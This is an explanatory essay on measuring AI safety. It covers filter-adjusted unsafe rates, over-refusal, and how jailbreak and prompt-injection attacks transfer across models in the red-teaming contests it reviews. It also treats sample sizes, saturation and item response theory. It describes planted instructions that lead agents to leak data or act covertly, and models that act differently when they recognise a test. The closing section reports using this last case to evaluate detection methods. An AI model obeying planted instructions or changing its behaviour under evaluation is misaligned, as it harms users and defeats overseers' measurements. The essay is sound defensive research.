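Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful prompts to a filtered model. The filter blocks 900, and the model gives 20 unsafe answers to the other 100. With the filter off, the model would also have given unsafe answers to 30 of the 900. There are then three defensible rates for the same model:

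| What the tester counts | Unsafe answers | Prompts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and model together | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Model with the filter off | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Prompts that got past the filter | 20 | 100 | 20% |

The 2% measures what a user of the company's service could obtain, and the 5% measures the model's training. The 20% is harder to interpret, because the filter has removed the most obvious requests and left the ones that are difficult to recognise. The cloud company Ubicloud calculates its rate in this last way, excluding blocked prompts from the denominator and reporting them separately, so that the model is not credited for prompts the filter blocked. However, two models behind different filters are then tested on different prompts, and the model behind the better filter gets the harder set.

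Artificial Analysis tries to imitate what a motivated person would do. It tests commercial models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, since anyone who downloads such a model can leave these filters off. This fairly compares what an attacker could get from each model, but not how well the developers trained their models to refuse, because a commercial service may also use a filter. Stanford HAI warns of a related problem with AILuminate, where the grades for filtered and unfiltered systems come from different models and are not directly comparable.

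For open-weight models, even the unfiltered rate applies only to the version the developer released. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards on the downloadable models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Someone who retrains such a model can remove its refusals altogether.

Refusal is even harder to define for agents. In Arena's test, models that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for models that began by replying in words. According to 凤凰网, the model took some action before refusing in 29.5% of cases, which a judge who read only the final message would record as refusals.

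### From hand-picked prompts to ordinary use

Estimating everyday harm from a failure rate on hand-picked prompts requires combining that rate with how often people make such requests, as Yu and colleagues did with WildChat.

A score of 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests can't rule out an unsafe-output rate of about 2%, even on requests similar to those in the test. A model with a true rate of 3% would still answer 100 independent prompts without a single unsafe output about 5% of the time.

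Arena's test is closer to ordinary use, because real people wrote the requests and the size of the original pool is known. The 735 requests are about 0.4% of the 180,000 conversations. If the pool contained no other dangerous requests, a model that complied with 15% of them would do so in about 60 of every 100,000 conversations. The true figure could easily be higher, since Arena selected requests from only three areas of harm and may not have kept every one it found. It could also be lower for most products, because people visit Arena to compare models and some of them probably write provocative requests to see how the models respond. The 15% also gives each of the 15 models equal weight, regardless of how many people use each one.

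Over-refusal rates from XSTest and OR-Bench also can't be used to estimate how often a model would refuse ordinary users, because those prompts were written to look dangerous and most of what people ask doesn't. At Arena's proportions, harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by more than 200 to 1, so a model that wrongly declined even 1% of the harmless requests would turn away users in about 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations.

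## Whether prompts that work on one model work on others

People usually write red-team prompts against a few target models, and testers later run those prompts on many others. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers attacked the company's 2022 models, and HELM has since run a sample of their attacks on GPT-5.5. How much this reveals about a newer model depends on transfer, which is how well prompts found on one model work on another.

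### The transfer table

To measure transfer, researchers take the prompts that succeeded on each of several source models and replay them on every target model. They put the success rates in a table with a row for each source and a column for each target. Here is an invented example with three models:

| Prompts found on | Tried on A | Tried on B | Tried on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% | 50% |
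| Model B | 15% | 60% | 35% |
| Model C | 10% | 20% | 60% |

Each row contains only prompts that worked on that row's model. The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows how often those prompts work on the same model again. These rates are high by construction, but they are below 100% because some of the original successes were luck. The other six cells show how often prompts that worked on one model also work on another.

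Each row also shows the results a benchmark would give if its builders had attacked only one model. A benchmark built from prompts found on B or C would rank model A first, but one built from prompts found on A would rank it last, with a 60% failure rate. A is probably the safest of the three, since it does better than C on B's prompts and better than B on C's prompts.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this source-model bias in tests of language understanding. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter the easy items out of four datasets, then ranked all 18 on the items that remained. Models that shared a pretrained base with the filtering model nearly always fell several places, and none rose. They also examined a dataset that crowdworkers had written to fool particular models. In the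 two rounds aimed at RoBERTa-Large, most models scored near chance and RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. Few datasets written by crowdworkers to fool models existed, so the evidence on them is thinner than the evidence on filtering.

### Pooling several source models

If the builders in the invented example combine equal numbers of prompts found on A, B and C, the three models fail 28%, 40% and 48% of the test, respectively, and A comes out safest. Each model is still at a disadvantage on the prompts found on it, but those prompts now make up a third of the test for every model.

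A model has an advantage if contributors didn't use it to find the prompts. Suppose a new model, D, fails 40% of the prompts found on A, 25% of those found on B and 20% of those found on C. Its average failure rate is 28%, the same as A's. But contributors selected a third of the prompts for breaking A and none for breaking D. On the prompts found on B and C, which favor neither A nor D, A fails 12.5% and D fails 22.5%.

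If a set draws equally on $k$ source models, the score of any one of them is

$$t + \frac{d - t}{k},$$

where $d$ is its failure rate on its own prompts and $t$ its rate on everyone else's. For A, $t$ is 12.5% and $d$ is 60%, so three sources add about 16 points to its score and 22 sources would add about two. Two points hardly matter for a model that fails a third of the test, but they could triple the score of a model that fails 1%. It is therefore safer to compare two models on prompts found on neither of them, and ideally not on their close relatives either.

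Phang and colleagues also suggest pooling, but they note a problem it would not solve. Filtering with stronger models kept more of the items on which human annotators had disagreed about the right answer. A safety set selected for difficulty could likewise contain many borderline cases, and the ranking would then depend heavily on the judge.

### Three contests against agents

The best evidence on whether attacks transfer between models comes from public competitions, where people attack several models and the organizers can replay successful attacks on other models. Three large competitions tested agents and focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file, hoping that an agent reading it will obey them instead of its user.

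Unlike someone who asks a chatbot a harmful question, the user here is innocent, and the action may be ordinary, such as sending an email, except that the wrong person asked for it. The success rates below therefore don't estimate how often chatbots answer dangerous questions. One advantage over chatbot tests is that a program can often check whether the agent took the forbidden action.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute and that produced the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to that contest. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants attacked a simulated email assistant.

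| | Agent Red Teaming | Indirect prompt injection | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | nearly 2,000 | 464 | 839 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 | 2 |
| Tasks | 44 scenarios | 41 scenarios | 64 versions of one email task |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 | 461,640 |
| Successes | over 60,000 | 8,648 | about 3,000 in the main phase |
| Prompts kept | 4,700 | 2,679 | 208,095 |
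| Models in the replay | 19 | 15 | 4 |

The last column keeps far more prompts than succeeded, because Abdelnabi and colleagues released every distinct prompt, including the failures.

### The Agent Red Teaming benchmark

For a month in spring 2025, contestants competed for \$171,800 in prizes by making anonymous agents break their rules. They might try to get an agent acting as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records, or a sales agent to overcharge for insulin. Automated judges ruled on each submission, and human experts heard appeals. Attacks placed in material that the agent read had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks sent through the chat.

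Contestants broke every model on every type of behavior they targeted. Gray Swan reports that they broke the most robust model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 1.47% of chats.

To build the benchmark, the organizers applied a stricter judge and then sampled up to five successful attacks for each combination of model and behavior. With 22 models and 44 behaviors, they could have kept at most 4,840 attacks, and they kept 4,700. Nearly every model must therefore have supplied close to its full quota.

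When these attacks were replayed on 19 models with a single query per behavior, the models broke their rules on between 20% and 60% of behaviors. With ten queries per behavior, most models were near 100%, because a behavior counts as broken if even one of the ten succeeds. If every query had an independent 20% chance of success, ten queries would break about 89% of behaviors, so the steep rise is roughly what one would expect from a varied stock of attacks.

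Two of the 19 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest, and the attacks worked on them too. The high success rates therefore can't be due only to testing models on prompts that had already worked against them.

The organizers also published a transfer table, which The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes as covering twelve source and twelve target models. Attacks succeeded most often on the model they were found on. Those found on more robust models tended to transfer better to others, and related models shared weaknesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in similar ways, as did GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Some attacks also worked across different behaviors and models. One template, with only the harmful task swapped, broke 45% to 58% of behaviors on three Gemini models and 33% on models from two other companies.

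Attacks that worked on OpenAI's o3 were among the most likely to work on other models, but o3 was added late, when contestants already had prompts that worked on other models. The organizers warn that this may have inflated o3's failure rate. It may also have inflated transfer from o3, because a prompt developed on another model and then reused on o3 would count as an o3 attack that transfers to the original model.

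### The indirect prompt injection competition

In the successor contest, an attack still had to make the agent take the harmful action, and now also had to leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues then sampled up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario and replayed all 2,679 on the 13 original models and two others, except that four models without image support were tested on only 2,449. Attack success rates were much higher than in the contest because the sample excluded attempts that had failed there. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5.

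The source of an attack made a large difference:

| Attacks found on | Number kept | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

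The "at least 50%" figure for Opus comes from the table's diagonal, where each model was retested on attacks that had already worked on it. Even there, many attacks failed the second time. For this table, Dziemian and colleagues tried each attack only once per model, so luck affects every cell.

The attacks are also spread much less evenly across models than in the earlier benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for 344 attacks and Opus for only 44, because contestants had so few successes against Opus. Those 44 are less than 2% of the pool, but they have a large effect on Opus's score. Its 2.5% rate means that about 67 of the 2,679 attacks worked on it, and at least 22 of those, about a third, were among the 44. Without them, its rate would be at most about 1.7%.

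### Why attacks on robust models carry further

Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a more fundamental weakness that many models share. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, also reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks on robust models are "particularly likely" to transfer to weaker ones, but not the reverse.

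Much of this asymmetry follows from arithmetic, however. Suppose people try the same 10,000 prompts on two models. The robust model falls to 50 of them, the weak model to 500, and 40 prompts work on both. Then 80% of the attacks found on the robust model transfer to the weak one ($40/50$), but only 8% transfer the other way ($40/500$). In general, if $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of prompts that work on each model and $p_{ij}$ is the share that works on both, the transfer rates are

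$$T_{i \to j} = \frac{p_{ij}}{p_i}, \qquad T_{j \to i} = \frac{p_{ij}}{p_j}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{T_{i \to j}}{T_{j \to i}} = \frac{p_j}{p_i}.$$

The ratio depends only on how often each model fails, so the asymmetry can't show whether the attacks exploited something deep or something trivial.

The size of the overlap is better evidence of shared weaknesses. If the two models' failures in the example were unrelated, we would expect only 2.5 prompts to work on both, but 40 did. The overlap in the real contests was also far larger than chance would produce. Attacks found on Opus worked on 44% to 81% of tries against models that had failed on less than 9% of attempts during the contest.

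Those figures probably overstate the overlap. Contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge may inflate transfer. Contestants also broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. The 44 attacks that broke it therefore come mostly from a few scenarios, presumably easy ones, where other models may have been vulnerable to almost anything. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would remove this bias. With only 44 attacks, each rate also has a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points.

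This asymmetry affects which models a fixed set of prompts can compare. Nearly all prompts found on weak models fail on strong ones, so they provide little information about strong models. This may partly explain why models from 2026 score so well on the crowdworkers' attacks from 2022. Prompts found on a robust model can separate a wider range of models, but they take more work to collect. In this contest, a success took about 200 attempts on Opus and about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

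### Replaying attacks on models outside the contest

LLMail-Inject is a cleaner test of transfer because Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed its attacks on models that no entrant had targeted. The contest ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Each entrant wrote an email to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send an unauthorized message. The assistant ran on either Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, protected by various defenses. For the second phase, the organizers strengthened the defenses and blocked close copies of earlier attacks.

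Fewer than 1% of submissions in the main phase fully succeeded. Full success required the assistant to retrieve the email, the defenses to miss it, and the assistant to send exactly the right message to the right address.

The replay on new models gave these results:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% |
| Meta SecAlign | 32% |
| GPT-5, with high reasoning effort | 23% |

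These rates are not comparable with the contest's 1%, because in the replay an attack only had to trigger an unauthorized action and did not have to get past a detector.

The result for Meta SecAlign is the most striking because Meta trained that model specifically to resist prompt injection. On older benchmarks it had failed less than 5% of the time, and GPT-5 had failed at most 0.2% of the time on tests with agents. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of attacks. The older benchmarks contain between 100 and 1,000 attacks built from a few templates, and a model can learn to resist those templates while remaining vulnerable to attacks that hundreds of people think up. A low failure rate on one fixed set of attacks may therefore be a poor guide to the failure rate on another.

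GPT-4o had the highest rate, possibly because it is closely related to GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models that entrants attacked. But the four models differ in many other ways, so the replay can't show whether the cause was this relationship or a general weakness in GPT-4o.

The attacks also transferred between tasks. Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the same emails to a GPT-4o data-analysis agent, and 37% of the attacks worked. When a language model rewrote attacks for a new goal, 45% got calendar entries deleted and 28% got a file uploaded. This supports using the set beyond email, but only cautiously, since the success rate can fall from 58% to 28% on another task and so isn't a stable property of the model.

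### Why the same text affects different models

The same text can mislead several models, even though companies train them separately. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers the explanation that models trained on similar data learn to give similar outputs for similar inputs, even if their internal workings differ.

Their mathematical example is a network that turns an input $x$ into a list of internal numbers $\phi(x)$ and then into an output $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $w$ is a list of weights. A second network scrambles the internal numbers with an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusts its weights to compensate:

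$$\tilde{f}(x) = (Q^{\top} w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x) = f(x).$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any text that misleads one also misleads the other. But adding $\delta$ directly to their internal numbers shifts the first output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, which will usually not be equal. In experiments with language models, Gupta and colleagues found that internal changes of this kind mostly did not transfer. Benchmark prompts are ordinary text, which can transfer between models.

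Real models compute only roughly similar functions, so we need to know which pairs are similar enough for prompts to transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open-weight models from three families. Their work is closer to ordinary safety benchmarks than the contests are, because it uses harmful questions to chat models. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 ways of disguising them, collected ten answers from each model to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts, and had a judge rate each answer from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength on a model is its average rating over the ten answers.

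To measure similarity, they gave the models 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that a model represents most similarly. They then compared two models' lists by dividing the number of links that both models share by the number that appear in either:

$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}.$$

Here $G$ and $G'$ are the two sets of links. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't depend directly on how the models refuse.

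The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similarity seems sufficient but not necessary for strong transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This correlation could have a hidden cause, such as similar safety training within a family. To test this, Angell and colleagues made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. Prompts that worked on one of the two models then worked more often on the other, even though the imitating model had never seen the other's answers to harmful requests. This is fairly good evidence that similarity itself helps prompts transfer. It also suggests that a model trained on a competitor's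 answers may pick up some of the competitor's weaknesses, and that source-model bias can extend to models from other companies.

### Where transfer fails

Some prompts hardly transfer at all. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested nonsense strings that a program had optimized against particular models. They found no consistent transfer across 13 open models, although earlier research had led people to believe that such strings work on almost any model. Strings did not transfer in either direction between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. On three of the models, strings from the sources that had looked best in the earlier research did not raise the success rate on average.

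Models whose safety training used comparisons between better and worse answers resisted the strings much more than models trained only to imitate good examples. On one of the resistant models, even strings optimized directly against it raised the success rate by only four points. This fits the findings of Angell and colleagues, since a prompt that is weak against the model it was developed on has little success to transfer to other models.

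These results are consistent with those from the contests. People write prompts that make sense as language, and models trained on the same language may interpret them similarly. A string that a program has tuned to one model's calculations is more like the internal changes that Gupta and colleagues studied. If a benchmark mixes human prompts with optimized strings, the two types may therefore transfer to other models very differently.

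When a prompt fails to transfer, the new model is not always safer. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 older jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models because those models could not follow complicated instructions. They gave confused or irrelevant answers, which the judge correctly did not count as harmful. A more capable version of the same model might understand the prompt and comply.

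Attacks that don't transfer can also be useful. Dziemian and colleagues kept most of their attacks private but published 95 that had succeeded on Qwen and on none of the closed models. Researchers can study these examples with less risk to the closed models, but the public sample is a poor test of those models for the same reason.

### Old prompts on later models

Old prompts generally work less well on newer models. *JailMeter* reports lower success rates on newer models, most clearly within a family. In the indirect prompt injection replay, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45% of the attacks and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, on 16%. Part of that gap is source-model bias, since 344 of the attacks had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 had worked on it again, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have failed on about 37% of the remaining attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro on at most 18%.

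By mid-2026, Claude models had nearly saturated the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Anthropic replaced it with a newer set of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which it had developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's results from July. They give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

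| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 20.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |

Anthropic's rate fell by more than half between two models, while OpenAI's barely changed, so newer models evidently don't always resist these attacks much better. Anthropic helped develop the test, and its models did best on it, so some of its lead could reflect greater familiarity with this type of attack. Companies that took part in the competition had also received the attacks on their own models to help them improve.

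A low attack success rate on old prompts can hide a higher rate on new ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) attacked recent Claude models with fixed templates and with automated methods that adjust each attempt to the model's replies. The templates had a success rate near zero on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The strongest adaptive method succeeded in between 5% and 9% of attempts on those two models and the newer Fable 5.1. On the two families of attack that all three models faced, Fable 5.1 had the highest rate, at 8.2%, compared with 2.7% for Fable 5. A tester using only the templates would have judged Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 almost perfectly safe, and could not have predicted that Fable 5.1 would do worse against adaptive attacks.

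## How to measure what a fixed test set still tells us

As newer models fail fewer of the old prompts, their scores bunch together near the top, and a small gap between two scores may be due to chance. A tester can calculate how many prompts a comparison needs, check whether the leading scores differ by more than chance would explain, and identify the prompts that some models still fail and others pass.

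### How many items a comparison needs

Suppose two models have true unsafe-output rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models are equally safe. If each model answers $n$ unrelated prompts once, the tester needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

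The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. Telling 1% from 2% takes

$$7.85 \times \frac{0.0099 + 0.0196}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

items per model. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500, although one model is again twice as unsafe as the other. What matters is the number of failures. In both cases the safer model fails about 23 prompts and the other about 47, so every tenfold improvement in safety calls for ten times as many prompts.

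The same formula gives the smallest rate that a tester could reliably tell from 1% on some familiar sets:

| Test set | Items | Distinguishable from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | about 10% |
| HarmBench, as HELM uses it | 400 | about 4% |
| Anthropic red-team set, as HELM uses it | about 1,000 | about 2.7% |
| AILuminate, one of its two sets | 12,000 | about 1.4% |

The first figure is rough because the formula is inaccurate when only one or two failures are expected. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the typical test set in current safety work at 100 to 500 examples. With 200 examples, a tester can detect only gaps of about 14 points or more when rates are near 50%.

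*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) simulated a developer halving a model's unsafe-output rate from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of detecting this was 19% on HarmBench, 23% on AdvBench and 59% on the largest of the eight suites, which has 2,100 prompts. Reaching an 80% chance would take about 4,670 prompts per model. When the starting rate was 8%, half of the suites were large enough.

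A set that is too small for comparing two models may still be large enough to put a limit on one model's rate. If a model answers all 400 HarmBench prompts safely, a tester can be 95% confident that its rate on similar prompts is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/400} \approx 0.75\%.$$

Two models with clean runs would both meet a 1% standard, and nobody could say which was safer.

Fixed sets have one statistical advantage, which is that every model gets the same prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. Let $d$ be the share of prompts that exactly one of the two models fails. The number of items needed becomes

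$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{d - (p_1-p_2)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For failure rates of 1% and 2%, the required number of prompts is still about 2,300 if the models' failures are unrelated. It drops to about 1,560 if half of the safer model's failures are shared with the other model, and to about 780 if all of them are. Attacks often work on several models, so the reduction could be substantial.

Near-duplicate prompts make results less precise than the number of items suggests, as do repeated answers to one prompt if the tester counts them as separate items. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, notes that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for this overlap. Tripling the standard error has the same effect on precision as losing eight-ninths of the items.

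Repeated answers still make the verdict on each prompt more stable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 answers per prompt from a small Llama model. A single answer matched the majority verdict on 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three answers matched it on 95%, so the paper recommends at least three. But repeats cannot replace new prompts. If a model answers unsafely 70% of the time on 2% of requests and never on the rest, only about 30% of the variance in its results comes from differences between runs. The other 70% comes from which prompts are in the set, and rerunning them doesn't reduce it.

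### The saturation index

The calculation so far starts from rates that the tester wants to distinguish. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) start instead from a leaderboard and ask whether its top models still differ. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best observed performance.

Their index uses the highest score, $s_1$, and the fifth highest, $s_5$. It divides the gap by its standard error,

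$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

$S$ is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

The result depends heavily on $n_{\text{eff}}$, the effective number of items. The default is $\sqrt{n}$, so a set of 1,000 items counts as about 32. With scores of 0.99 and 0.96 on 1,000 items, different choices give:

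| Effective number of items | Standard error of the gap | $R$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the full number) | 0.007 | 4.3 | almost 0 |
| 32 (the default) | 0.039 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 1 (size ignored) | 0.220 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

The ordinary calculation in the first row puts the gap at more than four standard errors, which would make it very unlikely to be due to chance. The same gap is well within the noise under the default.

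Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of the number of items because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise almost always look unsaturated. This is a reasonable way to put very different tests on one scale, but it doesn't estimate how much information the items carry. On a 1,000-item set, the index can indicate high saturation for a gap of up to 3.4 ordinary standard errors. A tester checking whether two particular models differ should use the actual number of items, reduced for any known duplication.

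The choice also affects the study's results. Replacing the square root with the full number keeps the benchmarks in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stay in the same saturation band, out of five. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

With that caution, 29 of the 60 benchmarks in the study had high or very high saturation. The share was 43% among those released in the previous two years and 55% among those more than five years old. This age trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and size were the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included other properties, with larger sets less saturated. Part of the size effect is built into the index's formula. If the set in the example had 4,000 items and the same two scores, its index would fall from 0.55 to 0.31.

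In the study, benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks had higher saturation rates, but they were also older, so it is unclear how much crowdsourcing itself contributed. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to rule out a useful effect.

Only one of the 60, AIR-Bench, is a safety test in the sense used here. Two others are related to safety: TruthfulQA, with a moderate index of 0.55, and RewardBench, which tests models that rate other models' answers. The findings about age and curation therefore come almost entirely from tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. A safety set could age differently, since developers can train a model to refuse a whole class of requests without making it more knowledgeable.

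The index is easy to apply to safety sets directly. For the eight models from 2026 whose HELM scores appear earlier, it gives:

| Test set | First and fifth scores | $S$, default | $S$, full number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-team set | 0.99 and 0.94 | 0.30 | almost 0 |
| HarmBench | 0.99 and 0.87 | 0.10 | almost 0 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.00 and 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.13 |

Each of these models comes from a different developer. The top five on the whole leaderboard would have closer scores, so their index would be higher. Even so, SimpleSafetyTests is clearly the worst of the three for comparing leading models, and the 2022 crowdworkers' attacks still separate some current models. The index can't show whether that separation reflects differences in safety or the judge's mistakes.

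A benchmark can also have a high index when models haven't mastered the task. LiveBench, a regularly updated general test, has an index of 0.99, although the top models score only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and say that better models may spread the scores out again.

### Item response theory

Both of the methods above treat all items alike. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from human testing, estimates how much each item reveals. In the two-parameter model, the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ answers an item safely is

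$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

"Ability" here means a tendency to give the answers that the benchmark rewards. It is usually scaled so that an average model is near 0 and most models lie between −2 and 2. The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering safely, and the discrimination $a$ is how sharply that chance changes around $b$. The item's information at a given ability is

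$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(\theta)\,(1 - P(\theta)).$$

Here are two items with the same difficulty, $b = -1$, and different discrimination:

| Model's ability | Chance of a safe answer, $a = 1.5$ | Information, $a = 1.5$ | Information, $a = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 82% | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.3 would require about 20 items of the first kind for a model at −1 and about 450 for a model at 2. The sharper item gives four times as much information as the first kind at −1 but almost none at 2. The items that best separated one generation of models can therefore be the first to stop being informative about a much safer one.

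Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted this item response model to six safety benchmarks, including 1,000 of the Anthropic crowdworkers' attacks. On those attacks, 67 of 77 language models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time. The estimated abilities of those 67 still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and the researchers conclude that item response theory can separate models whose raw safety scores are almost equal.

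Much of that spread comes from the scale. On 1,000 items, scores of 0.957 and 0.999 mean 43 failures and one failure, a difference that is clear without item response theory. The logistic formula stretches scores near the ceiling, so the two models end up nearly five units apart. Scores of 0.998 and 0.999 would also move apart, but the evidence for ranking those models would still be a single extra failure, because item response theory can weight the observed failures more sensibly but can't add to them.

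### Shorter tests

If a few items carry most of the information, a short test should rank models almost as well as a long one. In adaptive testing, a program estimates a model's ability after each answer and then picks the most informative remaining item. Spagliardi and colleagues measured how closely rankings from such tests matched the full benchmark's ranking of ten models left out of the fitting:

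| Benchmark | Items | Adaptive items needed for a rank correlation of about 0.9 | Correlation with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic red-team set | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP, biology questions | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

Randomly chosen items did as well as adaptively chosen ones on HarmBench. On the sixth benchmark, SafetyBench, they did better, reaching 0.9 with about 556 items, while the adaptive method had not reached it with 3,000. So part of the saving comes from adaptive selection and part from redundancy among the items, which would let any reasonable sample reproduce the ranking.

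The largest study of this kind is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, which the UK AI Security Institute published in August 2026. They collected answers from 192 models to eight benchmarks totaling 5,255 items. About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another set of harmful requests) or OR-Bench-Hard, with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The rank correlations with the full benchmarks were between 0.92 and 0.94. With 50 items, random selection estimated scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

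The 192 models range from about one billion parameters to about a trillion, and ten good items can separate a small model that fails often from a large one that rarely does. Ten items can't separate failure rates of 1% and 2%, so this result is consistent with the earlier calculation, which called for thousands. Even with a rank correlation of 0.93 across such a varied group, the order of the top few models could be nearly random. Short tests are most useful for frequent checks during training, when a developer is looking for a large change.

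Choosing items by their estimated discrimination can also introduce the same selection bias as keeping prompts after one lucky success. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and used one half to pick AdvBench's 25 most discriminating items. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Statistically restraining extreme estimates raised this to 68%. The estimates also depend on the particular group of models tested, as Spagliardi and colleagues stress, so a short test tuned on current models will need recalibrating for later ones.

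A fixed set with known item difficulties can also reveal odd behavior that doesn't show in a total score. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones may be answering differently because it has recognized a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extra cautious during an evaluation, sometimes only on certain items. Checking each model's answer pattern caught at least 80% of the cases where the caution was selective, while wrongly flagging 10% of normal models. It caught only 35% of the cases where a model was cautious throughout, but comparing the model with its own earlier results caught most of the rest. A model trained to evade such checks might be much harder to catch.

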